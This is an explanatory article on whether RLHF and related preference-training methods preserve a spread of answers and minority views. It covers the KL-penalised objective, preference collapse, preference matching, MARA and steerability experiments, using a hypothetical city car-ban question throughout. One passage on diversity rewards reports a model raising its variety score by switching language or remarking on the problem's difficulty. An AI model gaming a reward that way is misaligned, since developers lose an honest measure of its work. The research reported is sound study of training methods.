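# Can preference training preserve a distribution of answers and represent minority views?

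## How preference training works and what a distribution of answers means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. The method suits prompts where most people agree on what makes an answer better. When people disagree, as they do on contested questions, the training may still push the model towards one kind of answer.

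In a hypothetical example, a prompt asks whether a city should close its centre to cars. The people who judge answers for the training, usually called labelers, see two equally well written answers, one in favour of closure and one against. Sixty per cent prefer the answer in favour and 40 per cent prefer the one against.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers begin with a pretrained model, which has been trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned such a model, GPT-3, into an assistant called InstructGPT. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, labelers wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate about 13,000 such examples. The fine-tuned model then wrote between four and nine candidate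 answers to each of about 33,000 further prompts, and a labeler ranked them. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise choices, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Because the candidate answers came mostly from the model itself, labelers could choose only among the positions that appeared in them.

From these choices the researchers fitted a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

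P(A preferred to B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers, r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

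Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If many labelers vote on the two car answers and the model fits their votes exactly, σ of the score difference is 0.6. The answer in favour then scores higher by the logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. At this stage, the size of the gap still reflects how the labelers were split.

Some information has already been lost, though. A gap of 0.41 could come equally from a city of firm supporters and firm opponents or from one where everyone wavers and would choose the answer in favour six times in ten. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-training methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) cite a result that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the mix of labeler types behind them, and that this requires rankings of three or more answers. Ouyang and colleagues collected such rankings,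 but their training formula broke them into pairs. The Bradley-Terry model also cannot represent cyclic preferences. If most people prefer full closure to closure with exemptions, closure with exemptions to the present rules, and the present rules to full closure, no set of scores can reproduce their choices.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model, now called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on about 31,000 prompts without any new human labels. The training objective is to find the policy π that maximises

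E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The first term is the expected reward, the average score of answers y that the policy writes to prompts x from the training set. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures that movement. For a given prompt, it is the sum, over all possible answers, of π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). It is zero when each answer has the same probability under both models, and it grows as the two distributions become more different. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, while a smaller one lets it move further to increase reward.

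Some arithmetic on the example shows the two terms at work. Let the reference model argue for closure half the time, and let the two answers score 0.41 and 0. A policy that argues for closure 60% of the time has an expected reward of about 0.24 and a divergence of 0.02. A policy that does so 90% of the time has an expected reward of about 0.36 and a divergence of 0.37. With β at 0.5 the totals come to 0.23 and 0.18, and the more even policy wins. With β at 0.1 they come to 0.24 and 0.33, and the lopsided one wins. The labelers' votes are the same in both cases. (The objective has an exact solution, in which the final split depends on β and on the reference model as well as on the scores.)

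*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by preventing a collapse onto single high-scoring answers. The second reason matters here because, without the penalty, the best policy argues for closure every time, since each answer against closure lowers the average score, if only slightly. The paper also introduces direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same objective but adjusts the policy directly on the labelers' comparisons, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop.

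RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an open training recipe that uses about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on roughly 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. The leading commercial models of 2026 go through many rounds of training, and their developers have not released full details. No program can check whether a city should ban cars, so a model's position on such a question presumably forms mainly in pretraining and in the stages that use written examples and preferences.

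### Wording, stances and proportions

A policy assigns a probability to every possible text. A user who asks a question once sees one draw from this distribution, and the distribution becomes visible only when many people ask the question or one person asks it many times. On a contested question, the useful unit is the stance, which is the position an answer takes, whatever its wording. The probability that a policy argues for closure is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that do so. Researchers need a rule for sorting texts into stances. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) uses four classes: yes, no, both, and other, which covers responses that are off the subject or give no answer.

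Papers on language models use the word "diversity" for several properties of such a distribution, as *Mind the Gap* (2025) points out in separating variety of wording from variety of meaning. If a model answers the car question ten times, all ten answers may argue for closure in different words, which is only variety of wording. The answers may also give different reasons, such as clean air or quiet streets, and a measure of meaning could well count those as distinct even though the stance is the same. Neither set would include the arguments against closure that a city councillor might want to hear.

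Rewarding varied wording does not reliably produce varied meaning. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) compares two diversity rewards, one based on a classifier that groups answers by meaning and one that counts differing four-word sequences. On open-ended prompts, the two gave answers of similar quality, but the word-sequence reward produced much less variety of meaning. On mathematics problems, the word-sequence reward did worse than no diversity reward, and the model often raised its variety score by switching to another language or remarking on how hard the problem was.

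Variety in the meaning of answers also needs careful interpretation. Semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning and measures how widely a model's output spreads across the groups. On factual questions, a wide spread signals that the model is uncertain. *More Is Not More* (2026) argues that on opinion questions it would instead reflect several reasonable viewpoints. That seems too generous as a general rule, because a wide spread may come from real disagreement among people or from uncertainty that no group of people shares, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. They add that a narrow spread can be right when the population in question mostly agrees.

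Matching a population's proportions is a stricter requirement than including each of its stances. If a population splits 60 to 40 in favour of closure, five answers for and five against include both stances but don't match the split. Ten answers are also too few to tell whether a policy matches it, because a policy with exactly those odds gives exactly six favourable answers in ten only about a quarter of the time. Checking a proportion therefore takes far more samples than checking whether a stance ever appears.

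### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

The fact that stances vary doesn't settle how a model should handle them. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for the field, defines three ways a model can be pluralistic.

Overton pluralism concerns what a response covers. It is named after the Overton window, political science's term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. The window for a prompt is the set of all reasonable answers, and an Overton-pluralistic model presents all of them, typically in one response. Asked about the car ban, it would give the arguments for closure, against closure and probably for closure with exemptions, and every user would get much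 the same text. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models towards this aim by rewarding them for presenting several defensible perspectives.

Drawing the window is difficult because somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. A badly drawn window produces false balance, where a fringe claim gets the same space as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a response could state how much support each position has, though they note that language models did this poorly at the time. In the example, such a response would mention the 60–40 split.

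Steerable pluralism requires a model to answer from a perspective the user names. Formally, the model receives a prompt x and an attribute a, which may be a value, a school of thought or a group of people, and its response must faithfully reflect a. Wu and Bodhwani use the example of a question about car-free streets, with the condition that the answer should put access for people with limited mobility first. A steerable model's answer would follow from that priority, perhaps recommending a ban with exemptions for some vehicles. A model would fail if its answers supported full closure whatever the user specified. It would also fail if it replaced the named group's actual views with a stereotype, which is harder to detect because the answer does change in response to the request. Developers must also decide which perspectives to allow, because few would want a model that adopts any viewpoint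 on demand.

A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population G if it is as likely to give each answer as G is. If the labelers are the population, such a model argues for closure in about 60% of its responses and against it in about 40%. Any single user may see only one side, so the property is useful for simulating a survey but rather odd for giving advice. Sorensen and colleagues do not recommend it for every use. They also point out that common opinions would appear often even where they are harmful, that many open-ended questions have no frequency data, and that a general assistant has no obvious population to match.

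Rafailov and colleagues object in passing that nobody wants a model to assert a misconception in half of its answers just because half of all people believe it. The definitions of Sorensen and colleagues can accommodate this objection because they keep a separate class of correct answers, which somebody can conclusively verify or with which the overwhelming majority of people would agree. The car question, however, involves both fact and value. Whether closure would cut pollution in the centre is a matter for evidence, so proportional matching is inappropriate there. The model should reflect a 60–40 split only on whether cleaner air is worth the inconvenience.

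Sorensen and colleagues also gathered early evidence that alignment training reduces distributional pluralism. They compared pretrained models and their aligned versions with human answers to multiple-choice opinion questions, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance from the answers of people in the United States rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma. It barely changed for GPT-3, whose aligned version came closer to the human answers on a personality questionnaire. The models are old and fairly small by current standards, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF because the aligned versions were trained in different ways.

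The three properties can conflict. A model that answers every car question with a balanced survey of views may fully satisfy Overton pluralism, but all of its answers fall into the class "both", so its distribution is far from 60–40. Success on one measure is therefore weak evidence of success on the others, and a claim that a model is "pluralistic" needs to specify the kind.

A target distribution also needs to specify whose answers it represents. Wu and Bodhwani separate what a model should do with disagreement from whose judgements define success, and they give a hypothetical case that also applies to the car ban. Suppose half of a population lives in the city centre, where 80% favour the ban, and half in the suburbs, where 20% do. A model that attributes 20% support to the centre and 80% to the suburbs still reproduces the overall 50–50 split while misrepresenting both groups. InstructGPT's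 reference group was much narrower than a city's population. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers, and they did not claim to have aligned it to broader human values.

A developer training a model on the car question therefore has to decide two things. The first is the target distribution, the mix of stances that training should aim for, which could be 60–40, an even split, a single balanced answer, or something else. The second is whose preferences to train on, since the 60–40 split describes only the people who were asked, choosing between the answers they were shown.

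## Preference matching: making answer frequencies follow the labelers' split

The labelers' own 60–40 split on the car question is an obvious candidate for the target distribution. The exact solution to the standard RLHF objective reproduces that split only for particular combinations of β and reference model.

### The best policy under the standard objective

For a single prompt x, writing out the divergence in the objective and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

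E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = β · E[ log( π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) ) − log π(y|x) ]

The product inside the first logarithm is not yet a probability distribution, because its values over all answers need not add up to 1. Dividing it by their sum, Z(x), turns it into one:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The objective can be written as β · log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* ). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy. Maximising the penalised reward therefore means bringing the policy as close as possible to π* in KL divergence (*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, 2026), so standard RLHF already has a target distribution, even if the developer did not choose it.

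The sum Z(x) cancels when we compare two answers A and B:

π*(A|x) / π*(B|x) = [ π_ref(A|x) / π_ref(B|x) ] · exp( ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ) / β )

On the car question, a 60–40 split among labelers means a score gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.405, so the exponential becomes 1.5^(1/β). The table shows the share of answers in favour of closure under the best policy, assuming for now that each stance is a single text.

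| Reference model's share for closure | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 1.5% | 37% | over 99.9% |

Only an even reference model with β at 1 returns the labelers' split whatever that split is. If the reference model argues for closure, the majority's preferred answer, 1% of the time, training with β at 1 raises that only to 1.5%. Setting β to about 0.081 would give 60–40, but that value works only for this combination of votes and starting point, and developers normally set one β for all prompts.

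*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024; published in the Journal of the American Statistical Association in 2025) introduced the term "preference collapse" for extreme cases in which the policy gives almost no probability to the answer a minority prefers. The paper identifies two causes. The policy inherits the imbalance of a very lopsided reference model, and a β below 1 exaggerates any lead one answer has under the reward model. With β at 0.1 and an even reference model, an answer preferred by 70% of labelers ends up with a probability above 99%. Both effects occur even if the reward model matches the labelers' preferences perfectly, so collecting better comparisons cannot remove them. Stopping training early reduces the bias, but the training objective still has a biased optimum.

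*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that the best policy under a KL penalty gives every answer some probability if the reference model does, and presents this as a guarantee against collapse. The proof is sound, but the guarantee is weak because it counts an answer as present even at a probability of one in a billion, when users will almost never see it.

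Xiao and colleagues also offer evidence that real reference models are lopsided. They sampled two answers to each prompt and compared the probabilities that the reference model gave them. One answer usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences between the same answers were much more even. They suspect that length is the cause, because a text's probability is a product over its tokens (words or pieces of words) and shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If so, the result is weaker evidence of lopsided stances than it seems. Each long answer is improbable, but there are many of them, so a reference model could give two particular texts very different probabilities and still take both sides of the car question equally often.

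### Removing the reference model from the target

Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty, chosen so that the best policy is proportional to exp( r(x, y) ) alone. With two answers, this returns 60–40 from any starting point. They begin with an unknown function R of the probability that the policy gives an answer, and they maximise the expected value of r + R(π) subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Requiring the solution to match the reward model leads to a differential equation:

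π · R''(π) + 2 · R'(π) + 1/π = 0

Its solutions are −log π plus terms that make no difference to the best policy. The new objective, which they call preference matching RLHF, is therefore

E[ r(x, y) − log π(y|x) ]

The average of −log π is the policy's Shannon entropy, which is larger the more evenly the policy spreads its probability over answers. Reinforcement learning has long used entropy bonuses, usually with a weight that the researcher tunes for performance. Here the weight has to be exactly 1, because the Bradley-Terry scores already encode the labelers' odds, and any other weight would raise those odds to a power other than 1, as β does in the standard objective. Preference matching is the standard objective with β set to 1 and a reference model that gives every possible text the same probability.

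That last point explains why the method fails in its raw form. OPT-1.3B, one of the two models that Xiao and colleagues trained, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which makes about 10^47 possible ten-token sequences, nearly all of them gibberish. Suppose a sensible ten-token answer outscores every meaningless sequence by 20 points, a very large margin on the Bradley-Terry scale. Each meaningless sequence is then almost half a billion times less probable than the sensible answer, but together they still have practically all of the probability. The reward model may not even score them low, since it learned from readable answers. Trained with this method, OPT-1.3B had a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable its text is from one token to the next) of about 2,344, against roughly 7 under the standard objective. The gap was smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 against 5.48, though one of its printed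 samples repeats the word "thank" for many lines.

The conditional version of the method applies the entropy bonus only to answers that have a probability of at least α under the reference model. For other answers, it applies the ordinary KL penalty with β at 1, so text that is improbable under the reference model stays improbable. Xiao and colleagues prove that the probabilities of the answers above the threshold are again proportional to exp( r(x, y) ). This theorem concerns whole answers, but the experiments set α at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, which is too high for most whole answers. At most ten answers to a prompt can each have a probability of 0.1, and an ordinary answer of a hundred tokens has a far smaller one. The researchers presumably applied the threshold to single tokens, in which case the guarantee covers only texts made entirely of tokens that are likely under the reference model.

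To measure the result, they sampled two answers to each test prompt and computed the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for the pair and the reward model's predicted preference. For Llama-2-7B, the average fell 29%, from 2.23 under the standard objective to 1.57 under the conditional method. For OPT-1.3B, it fell 41%, from 1.16 to 0.68. These were the largest reductions for each model. At the other values of β they tried, the best threshold reduced the average by between 13% and 26%.

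The improvement is consistent, but the remaining divergence is large. A policy that always gave one answer where the reward model was evenly split would score 0.69 on this measure, so an average of 1.57 is far from a match. The conditional method also roughly doubled the length of the answers in the two main settings. Although it agreed more closely with the reward model, its output was less varied, with lower entropy than the standard method's in every setting. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because the conditional method concentrates the policy on answers above the threshold.

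The measure also compares the policy with a reward model. The training data came from a public dataset about helpful and harmless behaviour and recorded a winner and a loser for each pair, and nobody polled a population on the test pairs. If the reward model predicts a 60–40 split where people would divide 80–20, a policy with a perfect score will have the wrong split.

### Penalty strength, reward scale and the direction of the penalty

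GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) start from the same formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (ICLR 2026), but they want a model to produce all of its high-reward answers, whatever the labelers' odds. They ask whether the usual objective has a solution that does this.

It often does not at common settings. With β at 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward of two equally plausible answers more than 10^43 times as probable as the other. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that the well-known reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used this value. This value would turn the 60–40 split on the car question into odds of about 10^176 to one.

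The scale of the rewards matters as much as β because only the ratio of reward to β enters the formula. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Bradley-Terry scores have a natural scale, in which a gap of 0.405 means a 60–40 split. Rewards of 1 for a correct mathematics answer and 0 for a wrong one have no such scale, so a β chosen for that kind of training has no particular meaning for labelers' votes.

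When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so they keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the penalty strength β. If labelers are evenly divided on closure but the reference model argues for it 99% of the time, the best policy also argues for it 99% of the time.

Some researchers have blamed the direction of the KL term. The standard penalty, KL( π ‖ π_ref ), is the reverse direction. It charges the policy for writing text that the reference model finds unlikely, but it does not directly charge for dropping text that the reference model finds likely. *ARMOR* attributes the loss of valid reasoning paths during training to this property. The forward direction, KL( π_ref ‖ π ), does charge for omissions, so switching to it looks like a cure. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the intuition comes from fitting simple curves to complicated distributions. A language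 model is flexible enough to match a target with several peaks in either direction, and the switch mainly changes what the target is. Under a forward penalty, the best policy gives each answer the probability

β · π_ref(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

where Λ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. On the car question with an even reference model, this works out at 89–11 when β is 0.1, compared with 98–2 under the standard penalty. When β is 0.001 it gives about 99.9–0.1. The minority stance fades much more slowly than before, but with a weak enough penalty it still fades.

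Their own remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards. In a batch of sampled answers, it counts an answer as good if its reward reaches a threshold. The good answer with the highest probability under the reference model becomes the anchor, z. Every good answer y then receives the reward r(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ), and the other answers keep their original rewards. The added term exactly cancels the differences between the good answers' probabilities under the reference model, so they all have the same probability under the new target.

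In the simplest test, the researchers rewarded a three-billion-parameter model for writing either 1 or 2. Under the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs settled on a single number, usually 1. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and still got the format right. In a second test, the researchers trained a smaller model on chat prompts with a reward model and evaluated it on creative questions. MARA with a forward penalty gave an average of 4.62 functionally distinct answers, compared with 3.96 and 3.88 for two standard algorithms. With the usual reverse penalty it gave 4.14, which is within the margin of error, and it brought no gain on a measure based on similarity of meaning. In a molecule-design test, MARA found about 4% more high-scoring candidates at the lower of two quality thresholds.

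None of these tasks involved contested opinions, and MARA would not reproduce a 60–40 split. If the answers for and against closure both pass the threshold, MARA makes them equally likely, whether the labelers split 60–40 or 90–10. If only the majority's answer passes, MARA does not raise the probability of the other. The same kind of correction can target other splits, however. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* shows, for a mixture of two bell curves, that the best policy equals the desired mix when the reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the desired probability to the reference probability. For a reference model that argues for closure 1% of the time and a target of 60–40, with β at 1, the rewards are 4.09 for closure and −0.91 against. The standard objective can therefore reach any mix of answers that the reference model can already produce, but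 the developer has to know the target and the starting shares in advance.

### Losing answers on the way to the optimum

The collapse in the test with 1 and 2 went further than the formula for π* predicts. Both numbers received the same reward, so π* would have kept the reference model's ratio between them. Something in the training process must have added to the imbalance.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute mode collapse to how often each outcome comes up. They define an outcome's advantage a as its reward minus the policy's current average reward. In their idealised model of training, the logarithm of the odds between outcomes i and j changes at the rate p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j, where p is the outcome's current probability. If two outcomes are equally good, the more frequent one therefore gets a larger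 push and becomes even more frequent.

They call the resulting collapse inevitable, which is too strong for RLHF. Their formula describes maximising reward alone, whereas a KL penalty pulls the policy towards an optimum that gives every answer some probability. The formula also predicts no movement if all rewards are equal, because every advantage is then zero. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, show how entropy can still fall in that case. When a model trains repeatedly on samples of its own answers, random variation in the samples can lower the expected entropy over time. Their result requires the updates to meet a mathematical condition, and it describes an average over many steps, so entropy may rise on any one step.

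Sinha and colleagues propose a correction called inverse probability scaling. The algorithm samples a group of answers to a prompt, counts how often each outcome appears, and divides each outcome's reward by its frequency. Rare outcomes then receive larger rewards, and the process stabilizes when each outcome's share is proportional to its reward. The researchers tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark of reasoning problems for which all valid solutions are known. In causal inference, models trained with the scaling recovered 44% of the valid solutions, compared with 16% for GRPO, the widely used algorithm that the researchers modified. They recovered 90% in three-dimensional reconstruction, compared with 32% for GRPO, and 61% in a genetics-style logic task, compared with 10%.

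Inverse scaling makes answer shares proportional to reward, but Bradley-Terry scores imply shares proportional to exp(reward). Scores of 0.405 and 0 represent the same 60–40 vote split as 10.405 and 10, yet inverse scaling would turn the first pair into 100–0 and the second into 51–49. To recover 60–40, a developer would have to exponentiate the scores first, giving rewards of 1.5 and 1 for the first pair. Sinha and colleagues also warn that frequencies from small groups are noisy when there are many possible outcomes, and that the method doesn't carry over directly to PPO with a learned value model, a common algorithm for RLHF.

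### When one stance has more wordings

Xiao and colleagues define preference matching over texts, but the labelers in the car example disagree about stances. Suppose the labelers are evenly divided on closure, and there are two equally good ways to word the case for it but only one way to word the case against. All three texts have the same score, so each gets a third of the probability, and two thirds of the model's answers support closure although only half the labelers do. If the labelers favour closure 60–40, the weights are 1.5, 1.5 and 1, and 75% of the answers support closure rather than 60%.

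Economists who model choices with the same formula call this the red-bus/blue-bus problem. If half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, adding an identical blue bus makes the formula predict that only a third will drive. The distortion could be much larger for language models, because a stance that takes a long argument to defend has far more possible wordings than one that fits in a sentence.

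The standard objective largely avoids this problem. A reference model that argues for closure half the time spreads that half of its probability across all the wordings it might produce, so splitting one wording into two doesn't change the total. Preference matching removes the reference model's bias towards one stance, but it also removes this protection. MARA has the same weakness because it gives every good text equal probability.

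An experiment by Sinha and colleagues resembles the duplicate-wording case. Their grid had two end points with equal reward, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by seven. A policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both end points early in training, but by the end nearly all its routes led to the first. Inverse scaling kept the two at similar frequencies because it counted arrivals at each end point, regardless of route. For the car question, the equivalent is to count stances instead of texts. *MaD-RL* (2026) similarly sets its target over categories of answers.

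### Should a share of wins become a frequency?

Even with a perfect count of stances, the labelers' votes may be the wrong target. One answer can win 60% of comparisons because it is somewhat clearer, even if the labelers don't disagree about cars. A model that gave the less clear answer 40% of the time would be worse. Xiao and colleagues limit their goal to prompts with no single correct answer, where the response depends on opinion or preference. This excludes factual questions, but votes on a contested question still mix opinions with mistakes and judgements of quality. A single split also hides which people are in the 40%. This problem motivates methods such as MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to serve the worst-served group first.

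With three or more answers, shares of pairwise wins can also differ from the shares of people who hold each view. Suppose 40% of a city's residents want full closure, 40% want no closure and 20% want closure with exemptions. Everyone in the first two groups ranks exemptions second, and the third group splits evenly between the extremes as its second choice. Exemptions then beat each extreme by 60–40, and the extremes tie. The Bradley-Terry model fits these results exactly, with a weight of 1.5 for exemptions and 1 for each extreme. Preference matching would therefore recommend exemptions in 43% of answers and each extreme in 29%, although only 20% of people rank exemptions first.

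That outcome is defensible, since the compromise is the option that most people could accept. Under distributional pluralism, however, the model would give the three answers in the proportions 20, 40 and 40. Pairwise votes show how an option fares against each rival, and turning them into frequencies requires a judgment about how much a widely acceptable second choice should count.

Such frequencies also have a narrower practical use than Xiao and colleagues suggest. In their motivating example, a restaurant chain has to choose between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, and a 90–10 split among customers would lead to a different decision from a 20–80 split. A manager who asks a preference-matched model once sees only one recommendation, so a single answer that stated the percentages would be more useful.

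## What training towards one view does to the others

A narrow default matters less if users can still get the other view by asking for it. For example, a model might argue for closing the city centre whenever the prompt is neutral but still write a good case against closure on request. Such a model lacks distributional pluralism but remains steerable. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training preserves this steerability by training models towards one side of a disagreement and tracking what happened to the other side.

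### Training on one side of a question

Their questions came from CDEval, a benchmark of 2,953 everyday decisions with two possible actions each. GPT-4 wrote the questions and research students checked them. Each question belongs to one of six dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede used to describe differences between national cultures, such as individualism versus collectivism. One question about tolerance of uncertainty is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, both reasonable choices.

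The researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, or pole, of every dimension, which makes 12 runs per model and method. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. They kept two topics, work and family, out of training, as well as a third of the questions on every other topic.

Three tests measured the models at intervals during training. The default test uses a neutral question and records which action the model gives the higher probability. The steering test describes one pole as a principle, such as putting individual autonomy first, and instructs the model to follow it. A question counts as steerable only if the model picks the matching action for both poles. The recognition test gives the same description but asks only which action expresses it, and the model must again be right for both poles. Every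 test shows the two actions in both orders and averages the results.

The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1 on questions outside the training set. The last column refers to a repair the researchers tried afterwards. The default starts at 50% because each dimension has one training run towards each pole.

| Test | Before training | After one-sided fine-tuning | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
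| Default favours the trained pole | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognises both poles | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows both poles when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |

Most of the loss came early, with steerability down to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 updates. Steerability was also about 1% on work and family questions, so the models had learned a general preference for one pole, not just answers to particular questions. All three models showed the same pattern.

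The damage was much smaller when the models answered in their own words. Another language model rated these answers on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested pole. When told to argue for the pole that training had opposed, Llama-3.1 scored 6.28 before training and 5.12 after it. Its answers still favoured the requested view on average, although it almost never chose the matching action in the multiple-choice test. The 0.9% figure therefore describes a choice between two given options. A user who asked a similarly trained model for the case against closure would probably get it, though it would be weaker than before training. The default in free text moved from 4.00 to 6.09 towards the trained pole, even though the models had trained only on multiple-choice questions.

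The DPO runs show that a model can have a one-sided default and remain steerable. GPT-4.1 mini's default became almost entirely one-sided at every penalty strength (β), but recognition and steerability stayed above 80% when β was 2. They fell below 25% when β was 0.05.

The RLHF results are harder to interpret. The default favoured the trained pole on 52% of questions with β at 0.2 and on 92% with β at 0.001. Multiple-choice steerability also fell faster under weaker penalties (lower β). In free text, however, the loss of steerability depended on how long training lasted, and the runs with β at 0.1 ended up less steerable (4.31) than those with β at 0.001 (5.38). Many of the RLHF models had stopped giving much probability to either answer letter. With β at 0.1, the two letters together had only 13%, so the multiple-choice scores for those runs compare two improbable outputs. The researchers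 ran each setting only once, so the effect of chance is unknown.

### Why steering fails

A model might fail to follow an instruction because it cannot identify which action fits the requested view, or because it can but chooses the other action anyway. Dierking and colleagues found that models mostly failed at identifying the fitting action and at following the instruction on the same questions. The models identified the fitting action but could not be steered towards it on only a small share of questions. They took this as evidence that the models had largely lost the ability to match an action to a view.

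To restore steerability, they trained the final Llama-3.1 models further on recognition questions alone. Steerability rose from near zero to 95% on unseen questions, and the default stayed on the trained pole for 90% of them. Steering in free text also recovered, to 6.63, above its level before any training. The repair was uneven across runs. One run kept its trained default on only 35% of questions, and another produced mostly malformed free-text answers.

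Such a quick recovery suggests that the opposing view was never erased. A simpler explanation than lost recognition is that the models had learned to pick the trained action whatever the prompt asked. Models with that habit would fail both tests, because each test requires picking the opposing action at least once. The habit would also explain why the same models could still argue for the other side in prose. Training on recognition questions would break it, since each action is correct half the time. The researchers point out that their recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the improvement may have carried over from one to the other.

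Their smaller experiment on survey questions also weakens the link between recognition and steering. It used 719 political questions from the Pew Research Center on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans hold opposite majority views. One-sided fine-tuning lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. If steering depended on recognition, the two should have moved together. (The untrained model was hardly neutral here, as it already gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the questions.)

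### When a quarter of the labels disagree

The RLHF runs with mixed labels are closer to the car question, where labelers split 60–40. Dierking and colleagues reversed the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions before fitting the reward model. With β at 0.001, the default favoured the majority's pole on 92% of questions when no labels were reversed, 93% when 25% were, and 70% when 45% were.

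A quarter of the labels thus had no visible effect on the default. Most of their influence disappeared in the reward model, which scored the majority's pole higher on at least 83% of questions in every dimension. The weak penalty then widened the gap. Sampling noise cannot be the cause, because the runs calculated the training objective exactly over the two actions instead of sampling answers.

However, randomly reversed labels do not represent a real minority well. Each question had only one label, so the training data contained no disagreement about any single question. The reversals also followed no pattern, so a reward model could do no better than treat them as noise. People who oppose car bans, by contrast, may have consistent reasons, such as access for disabled residents, and a reward model could learn to favour answers that address those reasons.

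The experiments also provide little evidence about how steerable deployed models are. Commercial training combines many objectives and may well include examples of adopting a perspective on request, which would counteract the tendency to always choose one action. Dierking and colleagues trained on only a single value, and they state that their setup does not characterise deployed models. Their multiple-choice questions also lack the balanced option that many assistants would give on contested topics. The experiments do establish that training towards one view can make another harder to elicit. For released models, Dierking and colleagues cite an earlier study that found instruction-tuned versions less steerable than their base models across a broad set of tasks, but that comparison does not isolate one-sided training as the cause.

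### Where in training answers narrow

Early evidence suggested that reinforcement learning made a model's answers less varied. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF on a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model that summarised Reddit posts. They sampled 16 summaries of each post. The summaries of each post were much more alike in wording and meaning after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning, but they contradicted one another about as often. Initial tests on instruction following, which is closer to how people use chatbots, showed no meaningful difference in diversity. The researchers suspected that their measures suited short texts better than long ones.

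They also strengthened the KL penalty to restore variety, but variety fell further. The penalty is meant to do the opposite, so the training runs may have ended far from the theoretical optimum.

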